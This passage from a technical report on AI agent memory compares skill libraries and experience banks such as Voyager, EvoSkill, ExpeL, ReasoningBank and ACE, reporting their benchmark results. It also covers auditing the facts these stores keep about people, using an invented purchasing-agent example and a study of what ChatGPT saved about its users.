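4. Another instance of GPT-4, the critic, reads the task and the agent's new state and decides whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the critic suggests how to complete it.
5. GPT-4 revises the program using this feedback. After four rounds without success, the curriculum proposes another task.
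6. If the critic accepts the result, Voyager saves the program in the library.

GPT-3.5 writes a description of each program in Voyager's skill library. The embedding of that description is the key, and the code is the value. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it, and Voyager combines this with feedback from the game to retrieve the five closest skills. New programs can call old ones, so a short entry may rely on several others.

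Voyager's skill library contains only skills that worked. The curriculum keeps separate lists of completed and failed tasks, which go into the prompt for proposing the next task.

The critic sometimes misses a success, as when it did not treat spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a mistake can keep a working program out of the library. Without the critic, however, the agent found 73% fewer distinct items. Because the critic receives only the agent's state and not the screen image, it cannot check whether the agent has built or placed something. The curriculum's instructions therefore rule out those tasks, and the library lacks procedures for them.

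### What the library added

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with a version that had no skill library, running each three times. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds each version needed, with the number of successful runs in brackets where some failed.

| Goal | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 29 | 21 |
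| Diamond tool | Never within 160 rounds (0 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Diamond pickaxe in a new world | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 |
| Golden sword in a new world | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket in a new world | 27 | 21 |
| Compass in a new world | 26 | 18 |

The library brought no gain at the stone stage, probably because the agent had few skills worth reusing so early. The gain for iron is weak evidence, since the runs varied by about as much as the averages differed. The results in a new world are more convincing. Voyager started with an empty inventory and a full library, and was faster on all four tasks.

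Voyager's library also helped AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, which failed all 12 of its attempts at the new-world tasks on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with the library. An agent can therefore use skills that another agent learned without having had the same experience, but it also inherits any mistakes in them.

### Skill folders and the SKILL.md file

Skills are now usually folders. Anthropic introduced this format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms support it, and users have installed skills nearly 280 million times.

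Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, `SKILL.md`. It begins with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in any form the author likes. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent loads all this in stages:

1. At startup, it loads the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens for each.
2. When a task calls for a skill, it loads the whole `SKILL.md`, which should stay under 5,000 tokens.
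3. It opens the other files only when it needs them.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that Claude can run a script without loading it into the context window. A model can therefore act on a number in the script without having read it, and an auditor who questions the model about the skill may not learn of that number.

People write many skills to record how their own team works. Jones notes in *Agent Skills* that an agent may know how to do a task in general without knowing a particular team's process. Agents also write skills, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to turn its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill. The format has an optional field for details such as the author and version, but does not require a date or source for anything in the instructions.

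Most public skills contain no code files. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) downloaded 767,430 skill folders and found that about 60% contained only `SKILL.md`. The median `SKILL.md` was about 1,200 tokens long, short enough to read in a few minutes.

### How EvoSkill learns from failures

*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes skill folders from an agent's mistakes. The agent answers a batch of training questions. A second agent, the proposer, compares the failed attempts with the correct answers and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one. A third agent writes the skill folder. The system then scores the agent with the new skill on separate validation questions and keeps a small set of the best versions. Once that set is full, a new version must outscore the weakest one to enter.

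EvoSkill's rule for saving a skill is stricter than Voyager's in one respect, because the skill has to help on questions other than the ones that prompted it. EvoSkill also logs every proposal with its score, so the rejected ones are recorded in that log but not in the skill folders.

Alzubi and colleagues tested EvoSkill with Claude Code and the model Opus 4.5. On OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.9% after they merged the skills from separate runs. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, it rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. They then tested a skill that EvoSkill had written for SealQA, which tells the agent to keep searching, on 128 questions from BrowseComp without changing it. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, or about seven more correct answers.

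These gains are promising, but each OfficeQA setting was run only once. The validation set had only 17 questions, so one answer could change the score by almost six points, and a useless skill could have entered the library by luck.

### Whether agent-written skills help

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 87 tasks in fields such as finance and cybersecurity. Skills curated by human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

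For three of these combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skill | Agent's own skill | Expert-curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
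| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Part of the loss was unrelated to the skills' content. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill took up the whole attempt.

Some skills misled the agent. For a task about a 3D scan, an agent wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and put a thousandfold conversion into a script. Both later runs used the script without questioning it, and the benchmark's checker marked the resulting mass as wrong by a factor of a thousand. Ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too. The scan file was evidently ambiguous about units, but the skill stated one interpretation as fact.

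In this test, the agents wrote instructions before they had ever completed the task. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule closer to Voyager's. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task, and software from the memory company Zep compiled skills from the attempts that passed an outside check. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

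Zep sells this service. The cheaper models mostly repeated tasks that the strong model had already solved. In a test of customer service at a bank, skills added 17.0 points on tasks that the strong model had solved in all four attempts, but only 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. The banking skills contained the names of tools that an agent would otherwise have to find in a knowledge base, so some of the gain may come from remembering those names rather than from a better method.

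There is less evidence on new tasks, but it is still positive. Chalef and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, learn from its own runs of a text-based household game and then play in rooms it had not seen. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt contained the same worked example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of task. In *EconSkills* (2026), a matching skill extracted from earlier runs raised success on new web tasks from 41.0% to 49.3%, turning 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures.

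Other results suggest that testing and revision make the difference:

- *Skill∞* (2026) reports 45.5% on SkillsBench without skills, 42.9% with skills the agent wrote for itself, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% after automated optimisation.
- *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to edit skills. The results beat having no skill in 11 of 12 pairings of a model and a benchmark, and tied in the other.
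- In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents wrote skills during investment tasks and loaded them in nearly every attempt, but accuracy rarely improved. Failure to open the skills can't explain that result.
- *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that self-created skills beat having none but remained below human-written ones.

An auditor should ask which successful runs a skill came from before trusting it, because the agent may have only guessed at a plausible procedure and written it down.

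### A skill from the purchasing log

Suppose the purchasing agent turns its experience into a skill after session 4. The code below and the cost-centre code 4410 are invented. The three-day wait comes from the agent's experience of Dana's late replies.

```
order_boxes(quantity, contact = "Omar", wait_days = 3):
    if quantity < 30:
        quantity = 30
    total = get_quote(contact, quantity, wait_days)
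    order = new_order("boxes", quantity, total)
    order.cost_centre = "4410"
    if total > 5000:
        request_second_signature(order)
    submit(order)
```

These nine lines contain at least five facts about the supplier and the company:

| In the code | Form | What it rests on | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contact = "Omar"` | Default | Omar acts for the supplier | Organisation dealt with |
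| `wait_days = 3` | Default | Dana sometimes replied late | Organisation dealt with |
| `quantity < 30` | Branch | The supplier's minimum is 30 boxes | Organisation dealt with |
| `"4410"` | Constant | The portal rejected an order without a code | Tool behaviour or formal rule |
| `total > 5000` | Branch | A guess from orders for 4,800 and 5,200 euros | Formal rule |

A successful order does not confirm all five. A critic like Voyager's, for example, would have accepted any signature limit between the two order amounts in session 2.

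Some errors would never cause a failure, because the portal would still accept the order. If the company raised the limit to 6,000 euros, an order for 5,500 would go through with a needless signature. If the supplier lowered its minimum to 20 boxes, the agent would still buy 30 for a user who wanted 20.

Success can even make an outdated skill more prominent. Zep's service ranks search results partly by this weight:

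*w* = (*k* · *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

Here *n* is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, *t* is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, *s* is how many of those succeeded, and *k* sets how much the initial estimate counts. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 4, a new skill starts at 0.5. After six successful orders it reaches 0.8, even if all six included an unnecessary signature.

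### Why a search for notes about people misses these facts

Suppose Dana asks the company what its agent retains about her. A search of the skill for her name finds nothing, although her reply times set the value of `wait_days`, which now determines how long the agent waits for Omar. A search for "minimum order" also finds nothing, because the code contains only a comparison with 30. Omar's name does appear, but without the word "supplier" nearby, so the reader must infer his role from how the program uses `contact`.

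Searching by meaning may do no better. Voyager's search compares a query with descriptions of programs, and this program could be accurately described as "orders boxes and submits them through the portal", which mentions none of the five facts. A list of the names and descriptions in a set of skill folders can omit such facts in the same way.

A fact can also be split between files. The instructions might tell the agent to write to the usual contact while a script supplies the address. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found leaks of passwords and other credentials in 520 of 17,022 public skills, and 76.3% of the cases required analysing the text and code together. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), adds that a secret may appear only when the program runs and its output reaches the agent. Credentials tend to have a recognisable format, but a signature limit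 or a supplier's habits can be any small number, so an automatic scan is likely to miss these more often.

EvoSkill's published skills contain defaults of this kind. One script runs a linear regression unless the input names another analysis. The `SKILL.md` file beside it uses unsourced dollar amounts from March and April 1970 as an example.

Zep's software replaces names and identifiers with placeholders, then scans each skill for any that remain. That should catch "Omar", but it would probably miss the three-day wait, which looks like an ordinary setting. Zep also stores citations linking each part of a skill to the events behind it. The copy that agents load by default omits these citations, so an auditor needs the full version that Zep prepares for human reviewers.

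## Experience banks that keep lessons and past attempts

An experience bank keeps what happened when an agent attempted a task, whereas a skill library keeps a procedure that the agent can run or follow again. The bank may hold the full record of the attempt, called a trajectory, or a short lesson that a model drew from it, and many banks hold both. If the agent ordered something from a supplier, the trajectory will usually include names, prices and the supplier's messages. The lesson may include none of these, so someone who reads only the lessons can badly underestimate what the agent retains.

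### Reflexion's notes for another try

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe an early design that keeps lessons for a short time. It works in a loop:

1. A model called the actor attempts the task, which produces a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It may compare the answer with the correct one, apply a fixed rule or ask another model.
3. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes. It then writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
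4. The program adds this note to a small buffer, which usually holds one to three notes, and the actor tries the same task again with the notes in its context window.

In session 3 of the purchasing log, the portal's rejection would serve as the evaluation. The agent might note, "I left out the cost-centre code, so I should add it before submitting", and its second try would succeed.

Shinn and colleagues call the buffer long-term memory, but it is meant to help an agent retry a single task. It persists across sessions only if a developer saves and reloads it. Otherwise, the purchasing agent would run into the same rejection with its next order.

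*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) uses this design with the same short lifespan. The buffer starts empty for each task and discards its oldest note when a fourth is added. The program also copies the notes into the trajectory it returns when the task ends, so a household that logs its trajectories would keep the notes, even though no later task loads them.

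Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. Their simplest evaluator triggered a reflection when the agent repeatedly took the same action and got the same result, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, while an agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

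*Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a written lesson adds anything to the raw attempt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, one version of the agent reread its last attempt before trying again. Adding a written reflection improved the result by a further 8 percentage points. But the evaluator knew the correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has. The agent also retried the same questions, so the gain does not show that a lesson helps with a different task.

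### ExpeL's two stores

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ExpeL, an agent that carries experience from one task to another. It practises on a set of training tasks, uses Reflexion's notes to retry the ones it fails, and saves its experience in two stores.

The first store is a pool of trajectories from every attempt, successful or failed. For a new task, ExpeL compares the task's embedding with those of earlier tasks and loads successful attempts at the most similar ones as examples. The model that writes the rules can use the failed attempts, but the agent does not see them during new tasks.

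The second store is a list of general rules. GPT-4 receives the current rules together with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a group of successes at different tasks. It can then carry out up to four operations, with no more than one on any existing rule:

- **ADD** writes a new rule and gives it a count of two.
- **EDIT** rewrites a rule and raises its count by one.
- **UPVOTE** raises the count by one.
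- **DOWNVOTE** lowers the count by one, and ExpeL removes a rule whose count reaches zero.

All the surviving rules go into the context window for every new task. Here is how the count of one invented rule could change:

| Operation | Why the model might choose it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| ADD: "Fill in every field before submitting an order" | An order failed without a code and succeeded with one | 2 |
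| UPVOTE | Several successful orders had every field filled in | 3 |
| EDIT: "Fill in every required field before submitting an order" | The portal accepted an order with an optional field left blank | 4 |
| DOWNVOTE | A newer rule covers the same point | 3 |
| DOWNVOTE, in three later rounds | The two rules still overlap | 0, so ExpeL removes the rule |

A rule's count is two plus its upvotes and edits, minus its downvotes. The count is a poor measure of whether the rule is true. The edit in the table raised the count even though new evidence had shown that the old wording was wrong. The prompt also reserves DOWNVOTE for rules that contradict or duplicate another rule, so a low count may mean only that the rule repeated another one. The count still gives ExpeL a way to drop bad rules, which some newer systems lack.

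### What the rules leave out

When GPT-4 writes rules, its prompt includes the instruction "Do not mention the trials in the rules" and a request for advice that applies generally. A rule about required fields should therefore omit Dana's name, the cost-centre code and the order's price, which remain in the trajectory.

One rule from ALFWorld was to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it. The agent had previously looked for a pan in drawers and cabinets, but with this rule, which didn't mention pans or stoves, it went straight to the stove.

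A model asked for general advice may still include details from particular tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions that another method, GEPA, wrote for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments and other everyday tasks. GEPA's instructions have headings such as "Domain-Specific Strategy for Bill Splitting Tasks", but they include the exact payment message "I paid for cable bill." The advice on organising files says to put those created in March in a folder for Rome. Both details appear to come from single tasks. A list of rules can therefore contain facts about particular people, so an auditor needs to read the rules as well as the trajectories.

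### ExpeL's results

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent in their tests, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the comparisons between the stores are still informative. In WebShop, the third test in the table, an agent has to buy a product that matches a description.

| Success rate | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 36% | 50% | 37% |
| Retrieved attempts alone | 31% | 55% | 38% |

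When the agent used both stored rules and retrieved past attempts, its success rate rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA's questions and from 40% to 59% in ALFWorld, a household game. The rules helped more on HotpotQA, where the agent needs good habits for searching and reading, while the retrieved attempts helped more in ALFWorld, where it has to issue particular commands in the right order.

The retrieved attempts had to be relevant to help much. When ExpeL loaded random past successes instead of ones from similar tasks, its score on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 42.5%, barely above the score of the agent with no memory.

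Zhao and colleagues also tried giving Reflexion's self-reflections to the model that wrote the rules. On HotpotQA, this cut the success rate from 39% to 29%, close to its starting level. They suggest that some reflections contained invented explanations that misled the rule-writing model. A wrong explanation in Reflexion's buffer affects a few retries of one task, but in a general rule it affects every later task.

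Rules can also help with tasks other than the ones that produced them. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the agent succeeded 70% of the time with the HotpotQA rules that GPT-4 had adapted, and 63% of the time without them. GPT-4 saw a few FEVER examples while adapting the rules, and without those examples the success rate was 65%.

### From workflows to playbooks

Later systems differ in how much detail their lessons keep and whether they learn from failure. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines from successful attempts. ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short lessons from successes and failures. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), by Zhang and colleagues, builds a long playbook of separate points. The most useful recent evidence comes from *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), which describes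 altk-evolve, a library that IBM uses in its own agent products.

| System | What it stores | Learns from failures? | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Routines with placeholders for particulars | No | 23.5% to 35.5% on WebArena with GPT-4 |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons, with the task and trajectory behind them | Yes | 40.5% to 48.8% on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| ACE | Playbook points, with counts of how often each helped or harmed | Yes | 42.4% to 59.4% on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1 |
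| altk-evolve | Guidelines, with the number of lessons merged into each | Yes | 79.8% to 89.3% on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2 |

WebArena tests agents on working websites, including a shop and a forum. The rows are not directly comparable because they differ in models, agent programs and, in some cases, scoring. For instance, the ACE figure averages four scores, some of which require success on every variant of a task.

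**AWM** prompts a model to find recurring sub-tasks, such as searching for a product, and to replace particulars with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Each step in the resulting routine includes a description of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action. In the purchasing log, AWM would probably record that an order needs a `{cost-centre-code}` but not the code itself, so the agent would still have to look it up. New routines can build on old ones. For example, after learning to find a place on a map by its name, the agent learned to find the place's postal code.

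The table may understate AWM's gain, because the baseline agent that scored 23.5% received more information about each web page than AWM did. When the baseline received the same information as AWM, it scored 15.0%.

ReasoningBank extracts up to three lessons from each attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. A model judges whether the attempt succeeded. That judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% led to similar results.

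Learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%, or about six more tasks out of 187. Adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because AWM stores routines for the agent to repeat, and the steps of a failed attempt are often wrong. ReasoningBank stores lessons, which can warn the agent not to repeat those steps.

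ReasoningBank prompts the model to leave specific websites and queries out of its lessons, but each entry in its file also stores the user's original request and the complete trajectory. The agent normally sees only the lessons, but anyone who opens the file can read everything the agent did. The system adds new entries without merging or removing old ones, so the file keeps growing. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) contrasts this with AWM, whose store grows only as the agent discovers different routines.

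**ACE** keeps much more detail in its playbook, because Zhang and colleagues think models benefit from long, specific instructions. One model attempts a task and marks which points in the playbook helped or misled it. A second diagnoses the result, and a third writes only the new points, which an ordinary program merges into the playbook.

This procedure avoids a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In their test on AppWorld, an earlier system rewrote its whole memory after each task. At step 60, the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory at all. In a separate test, ACE completed 76.2% of AppWorld's normal tasks when it added points one by one and 67.3% when it did not.

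ACE still depends on good feedback. In a test of labelling financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without access to the correct labels. In a purchasing system, a portal's error message is reliable feedback on a missing code, but an accepted order is little evidence of whether the agent chose the best supplier.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE that also revises its own method of building the playbook. It reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts, and its playbooks ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

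### IBM's evidence on how many lessons to keep

With altk-evolve, the model that runs the agent also writes one to three lessons per attempt, then merges lessons only if following one would amount to following the other. In Jayaram and colleagues' main test, 147 attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons, which the system merged into 191 guidelines. Of these guidelines, 144 each came from only one lesson.

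The team's first version condensed everything into 12 rules that read well but raised the share of completed tasks by only 2.9 points. The full set of 191 guidelines, drawn from the same experience, raised it by 9.5 points, so most of the benefit came from one-off, situational advice that a summary would drop.

A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a smaller selection of guidelines. It completed 39.9% of the tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and 55.4% with about 29 chosen for each task. The gap between the last two scores is about seven tasks out of 168, just above the five that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise. They also picked the best setting using the test tasks themselves, which could inflate its score. The gain from having some memory is well supported, but the best number of guidelines remains uncertain.

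In the same project, a rule that appeared in many lessons was wrong. The rule was to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the program returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. The team had to correct the rule by hand.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the number of lessons behind a guideline measures how often it recurs, not whether it is correct. Their system has no equivalent of ExpeL's DOWNVOTE, and they would not run a memory loop unattended unless it had some signal of correctness or age. DOWNVOTE might not have caught this error either, since it compares rules with each other. ACE's count of harmful uses would be a more direct check, provided the model noticed which point had misled it.

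*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tries to catch errors before they enter the store. Its model compares four attempts by two different agents and proposes one to three lessons. It picks the best attempt as a reference even if all four failed, so the system then has to check each lesson against the task's rules and the feedback the agents received.

When IBM first built this pipeline into its products, the merging step silently dropped some of the information attached to each lesson, including the count, but the guidelines still looked normal. An auditor relying on such counts or on provenance should check that the counts add up to the number of original lessons, a check that altk-evolve now runs automatically.

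The scores for altk-evolve and ACE in the table above come from different tests, so they do not show which memory is better. Jayaram and colleagues ran both systems on the same tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2. Altk-evolve completed 89.3% of the tasks and ACE 80.4%, but most of that gap came from the surrounding agent programs, which completed 79.8% and 72.0% without any memory. Memory added 9.5 points in altk-evolve and 8.4 in ACE. The main advantage of altk-evolve is cost, since it used about 40% as many tokens per task as ACE.

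### General rules or raw attempts

The raw record of an attempt keeps the exact commands, values and messages, so nobody has to decide in advance which will matter. But the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such records depend heavily on their original context and generalise poorly. According to *From Storage to Experience*, agents also tend to imitate a past success too closely, so a small change in the situation can cause mistakes.

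In one of the fairer comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which retrieves lessons, against Synapse, which retrieves whole trajectories, using the same retrieval and storage methods for both. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 40.5% of WebArena tasks without memory, 42.1% with trajectories and 48.8% with lessons. Lessons also did better with the other two models they tried.

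Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, found that whether lessons or raw attempts help an agent more depends on the task. Lessons worked better in online shopping and software repair, where raw attempts contain a lot of irrelevant page text and program output. In mathematics, raw solutions worked slightly better, probably because the reasoning was the useful part. Performance sometimes fell as the researchers added more raw attempts to the context window, but it held up better with lessons.

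This comparison somewhat favours lessons, because each raw entry contained one successful attempt, while the model could use several attempts, including failures, to write a lesson. Some of the lessons' advantage may therefore come from the additional evidence rather than the shorter form.

The disadvantage of raw attempts may also shrink if models are trained to use them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) stores experience as raw trajectories and trains the model to work with them, so it can later use new ones without further weight updates. Most other comparisons use models without this training.

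Shen and colleagues' results and IBM's both support removing repetition while keeping distinct lessons, though they also seem to conflict on how much to keep. Shen and colleagues grouped similar entries, kept one from each group, and found that a medium-sized store worked better than the full one. Their agent loads only a few entries for each task, and in a full store those few can be near-copies of each other. IBM's strong model did best with every entry loaded, but IBM had already merged the duplicates.

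For agents that work with websites and software, the evidence best supports loading fairly specific lessons, and selecting among them if the model is weak. Developers still have a reason to store the raw attempts, because the attempts are the only way to check a lesson or write a better one later. But they also contain everything that other people wrote to the agent, so a developer who keeps them has to treat them as personal information, even if the agent never loads them.

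### The purchasing log in ExpeL's two stores

ExpeL learns in a separate training stage, so this example assumes the developer runs that stage on the four recorded sessions before session 5. The log determines the pool's contents, but the rules are only examples of what GPT-4 might write.

| Session | Trajectory pool | Possible general rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exchange in which Dana states the minimum of 50 boxes | Ask for a supplier's minimum before ordering |
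| 2 | The order for 4,800 euros that passed and the one for 5,200 euros that waited | Allow extra time for large orders |
| 3 | The order that the portal rejected and the retry with a cost-centre code | Check for required codes before submitting an order |
| 4 | The notice that names Omar and gives the new minimum of 30 boxes | Confirm a supplier's current terms before each order |

Session 3 suits ExpeL best because it contains a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. The model can compare them and see that the code made the difference. The rule leaves out the code, but the agent can still find it if ExpeL retrieves the successful attempt.

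The two orders in session 2 are harder to handle because the one for 5,200 euros has neither succeeded nor failed when the session ends. If the developer's program labels it a failure, ExpeL keeps it in the pool but never retrieves it as an example. The agent could then see that the order for 4,800 euros went through but not that the one for 5,200 euros had to wait, even though comparing the two could help reveal the approval rule.

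ExpeL would not normally compare these orders as a failure and a success either, because they are different tasks. Even if the model were given both, the instruction to write general rules would make it more likely to drop the amounts. It might write "Allow extra time for large orders", which is sensible advice, but the agent couldn't tell from it whether an order for 5,000 euros is large.

In session 5, the user asks for 40 boxes. ExpeL ranks past attempts by task similarity and ignores their dates, so it might load the exchange with Dana as an example. An agent that imitated that example closely would write to Dana and refuse to order fewer than 50 boxes. The rule about confirming current terms could prevent this mistake by prompting the agent to ask the supplier again.

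None of the four rules mentions Dana, although the pool still contains her messages. ExpeL keeps a count for each rule but doesn't list the attempts that led to it, so an auditor could not tell from the rules whether "Allow extra time for large orders" came from one delayed order or twenty.

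## Counting what memory holds about people and organisations

Counting the facts a memory system holds about people requires reading its entries, because the system's design shows only where such facts could be stored. Researchers have read the saved memories of several hundred ChatGPT users to do this. There is much less published evidence on agents that buy, sell or negotiate.

### The counting procedure

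The count starts from the inventory of stores and has six steps:

1. Export every store, with the date and provenance of each entry if the system records them. Work from this copy, because background consolidation may change the original during the count.
2. Draw a random sample from each store, or read everything if the store is as small as Hermes Agent's memory file.
3. Split entries that contain several facts. "The user's wife Maria is pregnant" gives a name, a relationship and a health condition.
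4. Label each fact with its class and basis from the sorting scheme. Also record whom it identifies and whether it is sensitive, for instance because it concerns health or religion.
5. Have two people label some of the same facts independently. Compare their labels with each other and with those of any model that labels the rest.
6. Group the facts by person and organisation, and read each group as a whole.

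For seven entries from the purchasing agent's stores after session 4, the labels might look like this:

| Entry | Store | Class | Basis | Person it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar is the supplier's contact | Memory file | Organisation dealt with | Stated | Omar, by name |
| The minimum is 30 boxes | Memory file | Organisation dealt with | Stated | Nobody |
| Dana acts for the supplier | Mem0 | Organisation dealt with | Observed | Dana, by name |
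| The minimum is 50 boxes | Mem0 | Organisation dealt with | Stated | Dana, through the source |
| The minimum is 30 boxes | Mem0 | Organisation dealt with | Stated | Nobody |
| Orders above 5,000 euros need a second signature | Team memory | Formal rule | Inferred | Nobody |
| `wait_days = 3` | Skill | Organisation dealt with | Inferred | Dana, through the source |

These seven entries contain six distinct facts, because the new minimum is in two stores. Five of the facts concern the supplier or its staff. A search for names finds only two entries, but the auditor can trace two more to Dana by looking up where they came from. The auditor should report entries, distinct facts and people separately, since each number alone is misleading.

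### Checking the labels

A language model can label thousands of entries cheaply, so the quality of a large count depends on how well people have checked the model's labels. The simplest check is the share of entries on which two readers agree. For rare kinds of facts, this share can look high even if the readers are unreliable. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

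Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both readers assigned labels at random. Suppose each reader marks 5.8% of entries as identifying a third party. They would agree on 89% of entries by chance, mostly because both would leave an entry unmarked. If they agree on 93%, κ is only 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

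In *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), two people labelled 500 replies from AI assistants and agreed with a κ of 0.93. GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 99% of the time. The task was fairly easy, though, because the researchers had planted the facts themselves and the labellers only had to check whether a reply disclosed them. Deciding whether a note written by somebody else's assistant is sensitive takes more judgement.

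### What ChatGPT saved about 65 users

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated them to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and 58 of the 80 were men.

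The researchers searched the histories for the confirmation that appears when `bio`, ChatGPT's memory tool, saves something, then traced back to the saved text and the user's message before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 donors. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after about one in eleven user messages in these conversations.

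This method counts what ChatGPT wrote to memory, which may differ from what was still there at the time of the donor's export. It includes entries that the donor later deleted, and it may count both versions of an entry that ChatGPT revised.

| | Share of the 2,050 entries | Share of the 65 donors with entries |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something | 4% | 38% |
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
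| Special-category data, such as health, religion or political opinions | 7% | 54% |
| A mental state, such as a wish or a feeling | 52% | 97% |

To find requests, Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save". They detected a request for only 84 entries, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without being asked. The terms they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 donors wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed as many as it found, more than 90% of entries would have been saved without a request.

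GPT-4o classified each entry using the GDPR's definitions. Among the entries with personal data, 41% contained a name. Health accounted for 61% of the special-category entries, or about 88 entries, and 35% of the donors had at least one. OpenAI stated in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asked, so the training evidently did not always work. The exact percentages are less certain, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

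Half of all entries describe a mental state, but most are less intrusive than that may sound. Of the mental-state entries, 73% (about 38% of all entries) recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, such as wanting work-life balance. Intentions appeared in 16%, emotions in 14% (about 7% of all entries) and beliefs in 11%. Some entries were still intimate. One recorded a user's fear of failure when making career decisions, and another that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. The model's labels are more reliable here, since they agreed with the researchers' own 93% of the time.

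### How closely the entries follow what users wrote

Dash and colleagues report in their summary that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what the user wrote. They got this figure by calculating the share of each memory's words that also appear in the user's history, then averaging those shares. It does not measure the proportion of memories that were accurate.

The overlap rises with the amount of text in the comparison:

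| Text compared with the entry | Average word overlap |
|---|---|
| The user's latest message | 47% |
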